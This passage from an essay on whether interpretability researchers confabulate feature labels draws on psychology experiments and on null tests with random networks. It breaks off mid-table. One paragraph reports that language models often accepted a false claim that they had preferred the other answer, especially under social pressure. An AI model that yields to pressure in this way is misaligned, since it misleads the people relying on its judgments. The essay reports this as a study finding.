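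Only the 21% are clear cases of people giving reasons that could not have produced their choice. One participant picked an answer that attributed Lucifer's name "morning star" to the brightness of Venus. The page then displayed a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Some of these justifications still described the text on the screen correctly. One participant wrote that the answer gave a clear list of steps, and the substituted answer did contain one. This was not the reason for the choice, but the participant had read the text accurately, which is what someone labelling a feature has to do. The vague justifications are more worrying for interpretability because they would have fitted either answer, just as a label like "descriptive language" fits almost any snippet.

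Paid annotators still differ greatly from expert analysts. They read unfamiliar text on subjects they had no special knowledge of, and they couldn't compare the two answers again while writing their reasons. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Many of them probably had no strong preference, and people can easily forget a weak one.

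Wu also tested fifteen language models, which is relevant because models now write many feature labels. When Wu calmly told the models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. One model, DeepSeek-R1, went from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first reply contained only its choice and no reasons. Models gave in much more often under social pressure. When Wu told thirteen of them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Newer models may resist better, but if a researcher mentions the expected label to a labelling model, the model's agreement is weak evidence that the label is correct.

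### Signs in patients' drawings

Clinical psychologists used to ask patients to draw people and then infer the patients' personalities from the drawings. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes a 1967 study in which Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which details of a drawing went with which traits. Of the clinicians, 91% said that unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% that a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence. Many earlier studies had found that such links did not exist.

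The Chapmans then gave students drawings, each with statements about the person who had supposedly drawn it, such as "suspicious of other people". They had assigned the statements at random, so no detail in the drawings was related to any trait. The students still reported the same links as the clinicians. In 1969 the Chapmans got a similar result with inkblots.

Psychologists call this an illusory correlation. Suppose 20 of 40 drawings have unusual eyes, and suspicious people drew ten of those and ten of the others. People remember the ten drawings that have both unusual eyes and a suspicious artist, but suspicious people drew ordinary eyes just as often, so the eyes don't indicate whether the artist was suspicious. Watts and colleagues explain that people mostly rely on the cases where both things occur and neglect the others. An analyst who reads only top-activating examples has a similar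 problem, because they can't tell from those examples how often the same theme appears in text where the feature is inactive.

Of the studies of outside evidence, the one with students and drawings comes closest to demonstrating confabulation. The students believed they had found the links in the drawings, but they gave the same account as clinicians who had never seen those drawings. Similarly, the explanations given by readers of *Rabbit, Run* matched the predictions of people who hadn't read the passage.

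The students were not experts, however, and the Chapmans did not give the random pairings to clinicians. The manuals for the drawing test listed similar signs, so the clinicians may have been repeating what they had learned from a bad manual, which is an ordinary error rather than confabulation.

Dowling and Graham tested the effect of training more directly in a 1976 study, which Watts and colleagues also describe. They paired descriptions of behaviour with the scales of a widely used personality questionnaire, so that no behaviour appeared more often with one scale than with another. Undergraduates reported false links for six of the ten behaviours, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported them for nine. This fits the idea that training gives people expectations as well as skill, though the comparison is small and one course doesn't make someone an expert.

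### Fingerprints that examiners had matched before

Fingerprint examiners are a better comparison, because they are experienced professionals who study physical evidence and can take as long as they like. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at an unspecified time in the following year. A colleague then handed each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombing, an error that led to the arrest of an innocent man.

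In fact, each pair came from one of the examiner's own cases. The examiner had declared it a match five years earlier, and two other experts had since confirmed this. The examiners were told to ignore the background story and judge only the prints. One called the pair a match again, three called it a definite non-match, and one decided there wasn't enough information to tell.

The researchers recorded the examiners' verdicts without their reasons, so the experiment shows biased judgment but can't establish confabulation. The examiners may have seen different details the second time, or given the same details less weight. The story was also very strong evidence, because anyone who hears from a colleague that a pair of prints is a famous mismatch has good reason to expect a mismatch. But the examiners were wrong to let it affect a verdict that was supposed to rest on the prints alone.

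We also don't know how many of the five would have changed their minds without the story. Dror and Charlton addressed this in a follow-up with six examiners, who each judged eight pairs from their own old cases. Half the pairs came with a more routine detail about the case, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

| Earlier verdict | Information given | Verdicts that changed |
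|---|---|---|
| Match | Suggested a non-match | 4 of 12 |
| Match | None | 1 of 12 |
| Non-match | Suggested a match | 0 of 12 |
| Non-match | None | 1 of 12 |

Overall, examiners changed four of 24 verdicts when given misleading information and two of 24 when given none. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. All four changes went in the direction of the information, which is some evidence that it mattered, but the effect was much weaker than when four of five examiners changed their verdicts. Some experts also contradict themselves without any outside influence, so a researcher who labels a feature differently a year later has not necessarily been biased.

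Dror and colleagues had earlier found that context mainly matters when the evidence is unclear. They had 27 students judge 96 pairs of prints. Before some pairs, the students read about violent crimes and saw disturbing photographs. In the strongest condition, the words "guilty" and "same" also flashed briefly on the screen. Students called 47% of unclear pairs a match without context and 66% in this condition, while their judgments of clear pairs hardly changed. Every student went through the conditions in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have contributed.

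If the same holds for features, expectations should do little harm to a label like "Arabic script", at least where the feature is strongly active and nearly every token is Arabic. They should do more harm where the feature is barely active or the snippets have no obvious theme. Testing labellers only on the clearest features would therefore underestimate the problem.

### White wine dyed red

Expectations can also affect how people describe what they smell. Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001), in *The Color of Odors*, gave a white and a red Bordeaux to 54 undergraduates studying wine science. The students listed the smells they noticed and decided which wine smelled more strongly of each one. A week later they received the same list and two glasses of the white wine, one dyed red. They mostly gave the dyed wine the words they had used for the real red wine, such as blackcurrant and raspberry,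 and gave the undyed wine words such as pear and lychee.

The participants in this experiment were students, so it doesn't prove that wine experts are frauds, as people often claim. Morrot and colleagues also estimate from their other tests that people can tell red wine from white by smell alone about 70% of the time. They analysed thousands of tasting notes by professionals, who described red wines mostly with red or dark objects and white wines with pale ones, but these notes can't show what the professionals would have written about a dyed wine.

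The method has weaknesses too. A student who had "blackcurrant" on the list but smelled it in neither glass still had to assign it to one, and would naturally pick the red. So some answers may have been guesses based on colour. Other researchers criticised this forced choice in *How to transform the odor of a white wine* (2022).

The dye may also have had a smell. To check, Morrot and colleagues had 50 other people try to find the odd one out among three opaque glasses. They succeeded in 120 of 300 attempts, when guessing would give about 100. The researchers concluded that people couldn't tell the wines apart. But guessing would produce 120 or more correct answers only about 1% of the time, so a few people may have noticed a slight difference. A difference this faint seems unlikely to make a white wine smell like a red one.

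A later experiment with more experienced tasters supports the main finding. According to International Wine Challenge's *Fake rosé news*, they judged a white wine dyed pink to be more like a rosé than like the white wine it was, and associated it with red fruit.

Morrot and colleagues call the effect a perceptual illusion and think it arises when people put a smell into words. The effect also comes close to confabulation as defined here. The dyed wine and the real red wine smelled different but looked alike, and the students described them in much the same way. If the students sincerely believed they were reporting a smell, the smell contributed much less to their descriptions than they thought. The forced choice makes it hard to tell how many believed this.

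### Experimenters who expected a result

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and colleagues studied whether experimenters tend to get the results they expect. Born (2024), in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, describes a version in which students trained rats to press a lever for a reward. The researchers told some students that their rats had been bred to be good at such tasks, and told others that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. All the rats came from the same colony, and the researchers had divided them at random. In each of five classes, the students who were told they had good rats got better results, and the difference was statistically significant across the pooled classes (*p* = 0.02).

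The students' records may all have been accurate. Students who expected clever rats may have handled them more gently or trained them more patiently, so those rats may really have learned faster.

A later experiment, which Born also describes, removed this possibility by using video. After learning to score friendly and hostile behaviour between pigs, 157 veterinary students watched two recordings. They believed one showed pigs bred to be sociable and the other showed ordinary pigs. The second video was a mirror image of the first, with slightly different brightness and invented pen numbers and dates. Students counted more friendly acts and fewer hostile ones when they thought the pigs were sociable. The combined effect was 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

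The pigs' behaviour was identical, so the difference must have come from the students. Either their perception or their recording was biased, and the experiment can't show which. A student might really see a nudge as playful, or might be unsure and tick "friendly". The result is weaker evidence of confabulation, since the scores presumably still depended mostly on what the pigs did, and an expectation that shifts a score is much less serious than one that produces a whole explanation.

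Such effects don't always appear. In *The role of the experimenter in a concept learning task*, eight experimenters tested 64 people after hearing that one group was bright and the other dull, and their expectations had no significant effect. With only eight experimenters, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The paper suggests letting future experimenters score and summarise the results themselves, which would give their expectations more opportunity to matter. People who label features have plenty of that opportunity because they interpret the evidence themselves.

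### Training, second looks and new evidence

The case for applying these findings to interpretability is that naming features shares some of the conditions under which expectations bias observers most. According to *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper about research on animal behaviour, observations are more prone to bias when researchers haven't clearly defined what they are measuring, when it is hard to perceive, and when recording it takes subjective judgment. Naming a feature by eye often meets at least the last condition, because there is rarely a rule for whether a snippet fits a theme. A researcher who hopes to publish a clean feature also has a reason to count borderline snippets as fitting.

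Working scientists seem to be affected too. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, found that studies tended to report larger effects when researchers knew which group their subjects belonged to than when they didn't. The two kinds of study may differ in other ways, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But the comparison covers professionals doing their own research, unlike most of the experiments with students.

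Being able to look at the evidence again protects against mistakes less than it seems to. The fingerprint examiners had unlimited time and the prints in front of them. In a 1960 experiment that Born recounts, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. He asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three, and told them each time whether their set fitted. Most tried sets that matched their first idea, such as even numbers rising by two, and 23 got the rule wrong on their first attempt. The rule was any increasing sequence, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake. Similarly, an analyst who believes a feature responds to Arabic script could test it on a hundred more Arabic passages without finding out that it also responds to Thai.

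The best argument against applying the findings to interpretability researchers is that they can get feedback that most of these participants never got. Nobody told the wine students or the fingerprint examiners whether they were right while they were judging. A researcher can write a new sentence, predict whether the feature will respond, and find out within seconds. Expectations also have little effect on the results of some checks. Bricken and colleagues used a formula to count how many of their feature's tokens were Arabic, so hoping for a higher number could not have changed the count.

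The findings therefore apply best to a researcher's first interpretation of a set of snippets, and less well to a label that has passed a test it could have failed. Even then, the researcher who wrote the label usually chooses the test and decides how to interpret a disappointing result. When the base64 feature showed a low correlation, for example, the researchers mostly blamed their own definition of base64.

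None of these experiments tested interpretability researchers, and we can't infer from their results how often such researchers confabulate. Annotators missed 91% of swaps partly because they had little reason to care, and four out of five fingerprint examiners changed their verdicts after hearing an unusually persuasive story. We could test interpretability researchers directly by giving them the wrong snippets for a feature they already had a theory about and checking whether they described the snippets or the theory.

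## Whether people tell equally good stories about random networks and uninformative explanations

Besides swapping a researcher's snippets, an experimenter can test whether an account depends on the evidence by scrambling a network's weights, or leaving it untrained, and running the usual analysis on this null network. Suppose an analyst confidently labels 90% of the features from a trained network. If the same analyst labels only 10% of the features from a null network, confident labels are nine times as common when the network has learned something. If the analyst labels 85% of the null network's features, the ratio is about 1.06, and a confident label is almost no evidence that the network learned anything.

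Méloux and colleagues named their paper after a null test from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for chance matches.

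Most null tests in interpretability evaluate a method or a score rather than a person. A human analyst might be able to tell a trained network from a random one even when a score can't.

### Heat maps from scrambled networks

The best-known null test in the field comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and redrew the heat maps at each step. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heat maps can't reveal any real relationship between images and labels.

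Gradient maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output, changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from a method called GradCAM. But maps from guided backpropagation, which ignores negative influences as it traces the output back to the pixels, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network.

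Some other methods gave mixed results because they multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which lets the original picture show through. A map of a bird still looked like a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs in the map, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst judging by eye could mistake maps from a network trained on random labels for legitimate ones. That is plausible, but they compared the maps by eye and with similarity measures, and didn't ask any analysts to interpret them.

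Other researchers soon questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the images used. When each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, both guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also depended on how the weights were randomised. A method that fails one version of the test may therefore still be useful for some tasks.

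Passing the test doesn't prove much either. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new method, found that randomising the weights changed the maps a lot, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". This doesn't follow, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

### Probes on an untrained language model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a network's activations. If it succeeds, they often conclude that the network represents that property. Méloux and colleagues tested a version of the language model BERT with completely random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

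The random network's weights contained no information about films or opinions. But different words still produced different activity in it, so a probe could learn that the activity produced by a word like "awful" tends to go with bad reviews. A researcher who only compared the probe's accuracy with chance could have written a convincing account of where this network represents sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues therefore compare the trained network with *B* random ones and calculate

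*p* = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that random networks rarely match the trained one. One test compared ordinary BERT with 20 random versions. On sentiment, every layer of the trained network clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks.

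The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer must outperform all 20 to reach the usual 5% threshold. BERT's later layers also outperformed the random networks by a wider margin than its early layers did.

In a third test, on the small language model Pythia-160m, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the model's learned word vectors and randomised only the layers that process them. The word vectors already contained some geographical information, but the probe did better on the final layers of the trained model than on the randomised layers. So a null test can confirm a finding as well as undermine one, and it can show which part of the network produces the result.

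### Features from networks that learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix of their trained model, which kept the individual weights but destroyed their arrangement. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled network's activity. Many of the features it found responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or of documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The researchers wrote that they were "unable to construct interpretations" of these features that made much sense.

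This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that interpretability researchers can find a story in anything. When they looked at features from a network that had learned nothing, they gave up on explaining all but the single-token ones.

However, their paper describes the annotator as blinded only for the comparison between features and neurons, not for this judgement. Researchers who hope a trained network will look richer have a reason to give up sooner on a random one. Blinding would have been difficult, because the annotator saw which tokens each feature made more likely in the output, and in a shuffled network those tokens are noise. The researchers did publish the random features and invite readers to check for themselves.

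The human ratings also favoured the trained network, partly because of how features were scored. The 14-point rubric gives up to three points for effects on the output that fit the label, and features from the shuffled network got none. A shuffled-network feature that responded only to "nature" and had a perfect label could therefore score at most 11, while the median slice of a trained feature's activity scored 12. The three missing points can't explain the whole difference, since another group of random features scored 0, the same as the median neuron.

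When Claude wrote the labels and used them to predict when features would be active, features from the random network had a higher median score than those from the trained network. The random network had more single-token features, and these responded to the same token even when they were barely active, which makes their labels easy to write and use. Among features that were not single-token, those from the trained network scored higher.

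Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison on larger models, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the weights in several ways and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the labels and then used them to judge where the features were active. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest models.

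They also ran a control that should make the scores collapse. They kept the trained network but replaced each token's vector with random noise, drawn afresh every time the token appeared. The scores fell to about chance. Scores don't collapse this way for a network with random weights because it still receives the same vector each time "nature" appears.

A little algebra shows why that could be enough. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few items from a large set, in amounts *z*:

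*x* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = *z*₁(*Wd*₁) + *z*₂(*Wd*₂) + …

Multiplying by *W* changes the directions but keeps the amounts, so an autoencoder trained on *Wx* could still find a feature for each item. Real networks do more than multiply by matrices, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks may even make such structure more pronounced. They do not establish how much of their result this explains.

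A labeller who writes "the word 'nature'" can therefore be describing a feature correctly even if the network has learned nothing. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the label that the network learned a concept of nature, or from a high average score that it learned anything. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks. In the later layers of trained networks, the number of different tokens that excited each feature tended to grow, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random networks, most features continued to respond to one token or a few.

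### Random dictionaries for a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed each feature's direction at random. In another, they trained the directions but kept them close to their random starting points. In a third, they gave fixed random values to the weights that determine which text activates each feature, and trained the rest of the autoencoder.

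The researchers scored 200 features from each autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a label from up to 15 of a feature's top-activating examples, then used the label to predict which of 100 new passages activated the feature. It was right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the one whose directions were kept near their random starting points. The second autoencoder also did about as well as the first when the researchers edited facts, for example by making a language model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

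Training could move each feature a long way towards something useful while keeping it "near random". The researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between each direction and its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to something perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

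The third version is a stricter test of whether arbitrary patterns get good labels, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 (guessing would score 0.5). Some of the partly random autoencoders' best features had abstract labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". But the researchers picked these examples from the top of the list, and a dictionary with 73,728 features will contain some that match a theme by luck. They use their results to criticize the usual measures, but don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless.

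These results conflict less than they seem to:

| Study | What was random | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | The network's weights | The researchers | Little sense beyond single-token features |
| Bricken and colleagues | The network's weights | Claude | Higher median score for random features |
| Heap and colleagues | The network's weights | Llama 3.1 70B | Similar scores in many settings |
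| Korznikov and colleagues | The autoencoder's directions, in part | GPT-4o-mini | 88% for partly random, 90% for trained |

Model size can't be the main reason for the disagreement. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in small models, but in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, Claude gave the random features the higher median score. Heap and colleagues describe the 2023 scores as distinguishing the two networks well. This is true of the scores for predicting a feature's effect on the output, where the shuffled network did no better than chance, but not of the scores for predicting when a feature is active.

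The difference in the judges' tasks explains more. A machine score rewards any label that correctly predicts activity, including "the word 'file'". The human annotator also considered the output, which isn't sensible in a random network, and the researchers wanted features that revealed something about the model. The machine scores therefore don't show whether human analysts would invent themes for the features that aren't tied to a single token. The only human evidence here is the judgement of one team, which knew what it hoped to find.

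### People given uninformative explanations

Researchers have studied how people respond to poor explanations, though usually with simpler systems than language models. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use two tools by observing 11 of them and surveying 197. One tool, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The other, a version of generalised additive models, predicts by adding up a separate contribution from each input. According to Jude's (2020) summary of the study, the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much.

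The study is relevant because its participants were professionals using tools made for them. But people can trust a tool too much and still describe its output accurately, without inventing anything.

Placebo explanations, which have the form of an explanation but contain no information, are a closer match to a null network. Social psychologists had found that people are more likely to agree to a request if it comes with a reason, even an empty one. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested whether this also holds for software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, and received real explanations, placebo explanations or none. The placebos seemed to produce about as much trust as the real explanations, but with so few people divided among three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference.

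Other experiments suggest that people do notice when explanations are poor. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier and explanations of its decisions. When the explanations made little sense to humans, people underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they could see how well it performed. A correct explanation might have the same effect if the network works in an unfamiliar way.

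In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to decide whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants mostly followed their own intuition. Some received explanations that sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI reached its answer, and they were less likely to follow the AI than those who received none. So a plausible explanation doesn't always persuade people, at least when they have opinions of their own.

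None of these experiments quite matches the task of naming a feature. Participants were given an explanation and decided how far to trust it or the system, whereas an analyst has to come up with the explanation. People might reject a bad explanation from a machine but accept an equally bad one of their own.

### Guessing what excites a unit

A feature visualisation is an artificial image that an algorithm generates to excite one unit of a network as strongly as possible. Researchers have used these often striking images to say what units detect. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they help people predict what a unit will respond to. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), participants saw images that strongly excited a unit and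 images that barely excited it, and then chose which of two new images would also excite it strongly. As the 2021 paper's title says, ordinary photographs worked better than feature visualisations.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues extended the method to nine models, testing 80 units from each, and found that more capable models were not necessarily easier to interpret. This kind of test has a great advantage over asking people whether an image makes sense, because someone with a satisfying but wrong story should choose the wrong image.

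Colin and colleagues then tested people with almost uninformative examples. They replaced the images that most strongly activated each unit with images from the middle of its range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. If people could answer only by understanding the unit, they should have been right half the time. The 62 participants tested on the image network ResNet-50 were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials, and the 46 tested on another, ViT-B/32, were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials, both significantly better than chance.

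The participants probably worked by elimination. They could still see images that barely activated the unit, so if those images showed corn, the participants could reject a new image with corn in it. If so, they based their answers on evidence but didn't need to know what the unit responded to.

The new baselines change how the models compare. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people shown informative images were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues found that accuracy was 27 points above baseline for ViT-B/32 and 23 points above baseline for ResNet-50, which reverses the order. People still did much better with informative images than with neutral ones, so most of their success above chance came from the images meant to explain the unit.

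The participants in that control only had to choose an image, so the results can't show what they would have said about the unit. Colin and colleagues did ask for descriptions in their main study. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in six image models. For each feature, they showed participants an artificial image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps of where it responded. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

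Average confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68 across the six models, and it was a poor guide to how well people understood the features. People were most confident about DINOv2, which other researchers have treated as a standard for interpretable features. Yet they were worst at predicting where its features would respond, and their descriptions of the same feature agreed least with each other. Across the models, confidence correlated only weakly with how well the descriptions fitted the images (0.34) and with how well they agreed (0.30). Six models are too few to measure these correlations precisely, and all six were trained, so we don't know how confident people would have been about features from a random network.

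## Whether a feature's label predicts what the feature does

People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand a feature, so researchers have to compare labels with the feature itself. Someone who reads the label "Arabic script" will probably expect the feature to respond to Arabic, to affect how the model writes Arabic, and to be the only feature of its kind. The feature can meet one of these expectations without meeting the others.

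### When the feature responds

Most labels are based on the examples that most strongly activate a feature, and those examples depend on which text the researcher searches. A label may therefore fail to predict when the feature responds in other text. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences from four sources through the language model BERT and collected the ten sentences in each source that most strongly activated a given neuron. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about what songs mean. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, its top examples began with a date and described events such as the Battle of Britain. In novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. An analyst with only one of these sources could have written a confident label that failed on the other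 two. Across the four sources, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns.

The researchers attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in its activation space, and the sentences from each source occupy their own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to come from one cluster and share a theme. In a different source, the furthest sentences will come from a different cluster.

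If that is right, arbitrary directions should produce patterns as readily as neurons do. To check, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a neuron, a random direction or pure chance had selected them. Two people judged each set:

| How the sentences were selected | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
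| Top examples for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore no evidence that a neuron means more than an arbitrary direction does. But the annotators were responding to what they read, because they found far fewer patterns in random sentences. Individual annotators found a pattern 84% of the time when a neuron had selected the sentences and 33% of the time when the sentences were random, a ratio of about 2.6. Two annotators were about 5.8 times as likely to both find a pattern in a neuron's sentences as in random ones.

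Interpretability researchers reported patterns in 33% of their judgments of sentences that had nothing to do with any neuron. This is some of the most direct evidence that they can confabulate. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that some patterns came from an annotator's "(overactive) imagination", and the number of patterns did vary greatly between annotators. One found 23 in 40 sets, while another found 40 in 25 sets. But a pattern needed only three matching sentences out of ten, and ten random sentences from Wikipedia may well include three about wars, so some of the patterns were probably really there by chance. There were also only 29 random sets.

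The labels for neuron 221 don't suggest confabulation, because they changed when the sentences did. The mistake would be to assume that one source represents all text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that researchers may avoid the illusion by drawing examples from a varied collection of text, but says it could still occur.

A varied collection of text doesn't prevent a related mistake. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's experiments on a public model, Llama 3.1. A language model had labelled the features using a large general collection of web text. One feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", and seems to detect the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it and had Llama continue a sentence about a funeral, Llama wrote "casket" and never "coffin".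 Another feature, supposedly about Morocco, also responded to "morsel" and "morals".

This also looks like a case of too little evidence. People write about coffee much more often than about coffins, so the labelling model may have been given no examples that would have corrected the label. The label "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" is harder to excuse, because the feature was active on almost 97% of all tokens. The examples that activated it most strongly may have been about the climate, but the label describes very little of what the feature responds to.

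Other features behaved as their labels suggested, including those for sadness, lists and phrases like "would have". A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to words about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Ronge and colleagues were looking for problems and didn't sample features at random, so their examples can't show how many labels are wrong.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons, rather than features, in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 labels from the best-scoring 0.6% and tested them on new sentences. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the words and phrases that fitted its label, and only 50% of the words and phrases it responded to fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

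These are poor results for labels that had scored so well, but they don't suggest that GPT-4 ignored the evidence. When the researchers paired the same labels with random neurons, a score combining the two percentages fell from 0.56 to zero. If GPT-4 had written the labels without regard to the evidence, they should have fitted the random neurons about as well as their own.

A more suspicious case comes from *SAEExplainer* (2026), which introduces a new labelling method and compares its labels with published ones. Texts written to match two of the published labels didn't activate the corresponding features. The first label, "web development instructions", was about the right subject but too broad, since the feature responded to the programming language Dart. The second was "third-person singular verbs". Verbs like "runs" and "is" appear in nearly every English passage, so a labeller could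 find them in the top examples of almost any feature, though that alone doesn't prove confabulation.

### A head that attends to the previous token 42% of the time

Labels for attention heads can fail in the same way as labels for neurons. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examines how the Pythia language models complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. It describes head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one and copies information from it.

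In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) later built an AI agent that runs experiments on heads and describes what they do. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this head attending to the previous token, so the researchers checked the head on 150 passages of general text. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

That is much less than the name suggests but far more than the 2% expected if the head chose at random among fifty earlier tokens. The two teams also used different text. Tigges and colleagues used 70 sentences built from templates, where the head's supposed job is to carry information about a name one position forward. Their label may be accurate for those sentences but incomplete for general text, like the song label for neuron 221. Another team, which studied how GPT-2 completes acronyms, called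 some of the model's heads "fuzzy previous token heads", which at least implies that there are exceptions.

Haklay and colleagues also rechecked a label that several of them had helped to create. In an earlier study of how LLaMA-7B tracks which object is in which box, they had classed 40 heads as "value fetcher heads", which find the right object and copy it to the output. This time they tested each head on 500 examples, checking whether it attended mainly to the right object, whether it promoted wrong ones, and whether replacing its output made the right answer more likely. Some of the heads didn't behave as their label implied. A description can be true of a group without being true of every member, so this too is probably overgeneralisation and not invention.

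### What the feature causes

A label can perfectly describe what activates a feature and still mislead readers about its effects. In May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner of Anthropic described two features that looked like "green". They came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Both features responded to the word "green" in similar examples, and the output tokens that each directly made more likely were also about green. Both were active when the researchers asked a model to name the colour of grass in one word.

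Inhibiting Feature B changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting Feature A changed nothing. To find out why, the researchers looked at which later features each one connects to, giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together. Feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". Feature A connects to features for the colour codes used on web pages. The researchers therefore asked the model for the code for green, and inhibiting Feature A now changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

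"Green" is therefore a true label for both features. An analyst who sees Feature A active might then conclude that it made the model answer "green". The usual evidence supports that conclusion equally well for both features, but it is false for one of them. An analyst who sincerely presented it as a finding would be confabulating the causal claim, though not the label. The Anthropic researchers avoided this by testing the causal claim.

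They then assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, where inhibiting only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. The researchers scored it with

normalised rank = (rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for guessing.

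| What Opus saw for each feature | Average normalised rank |
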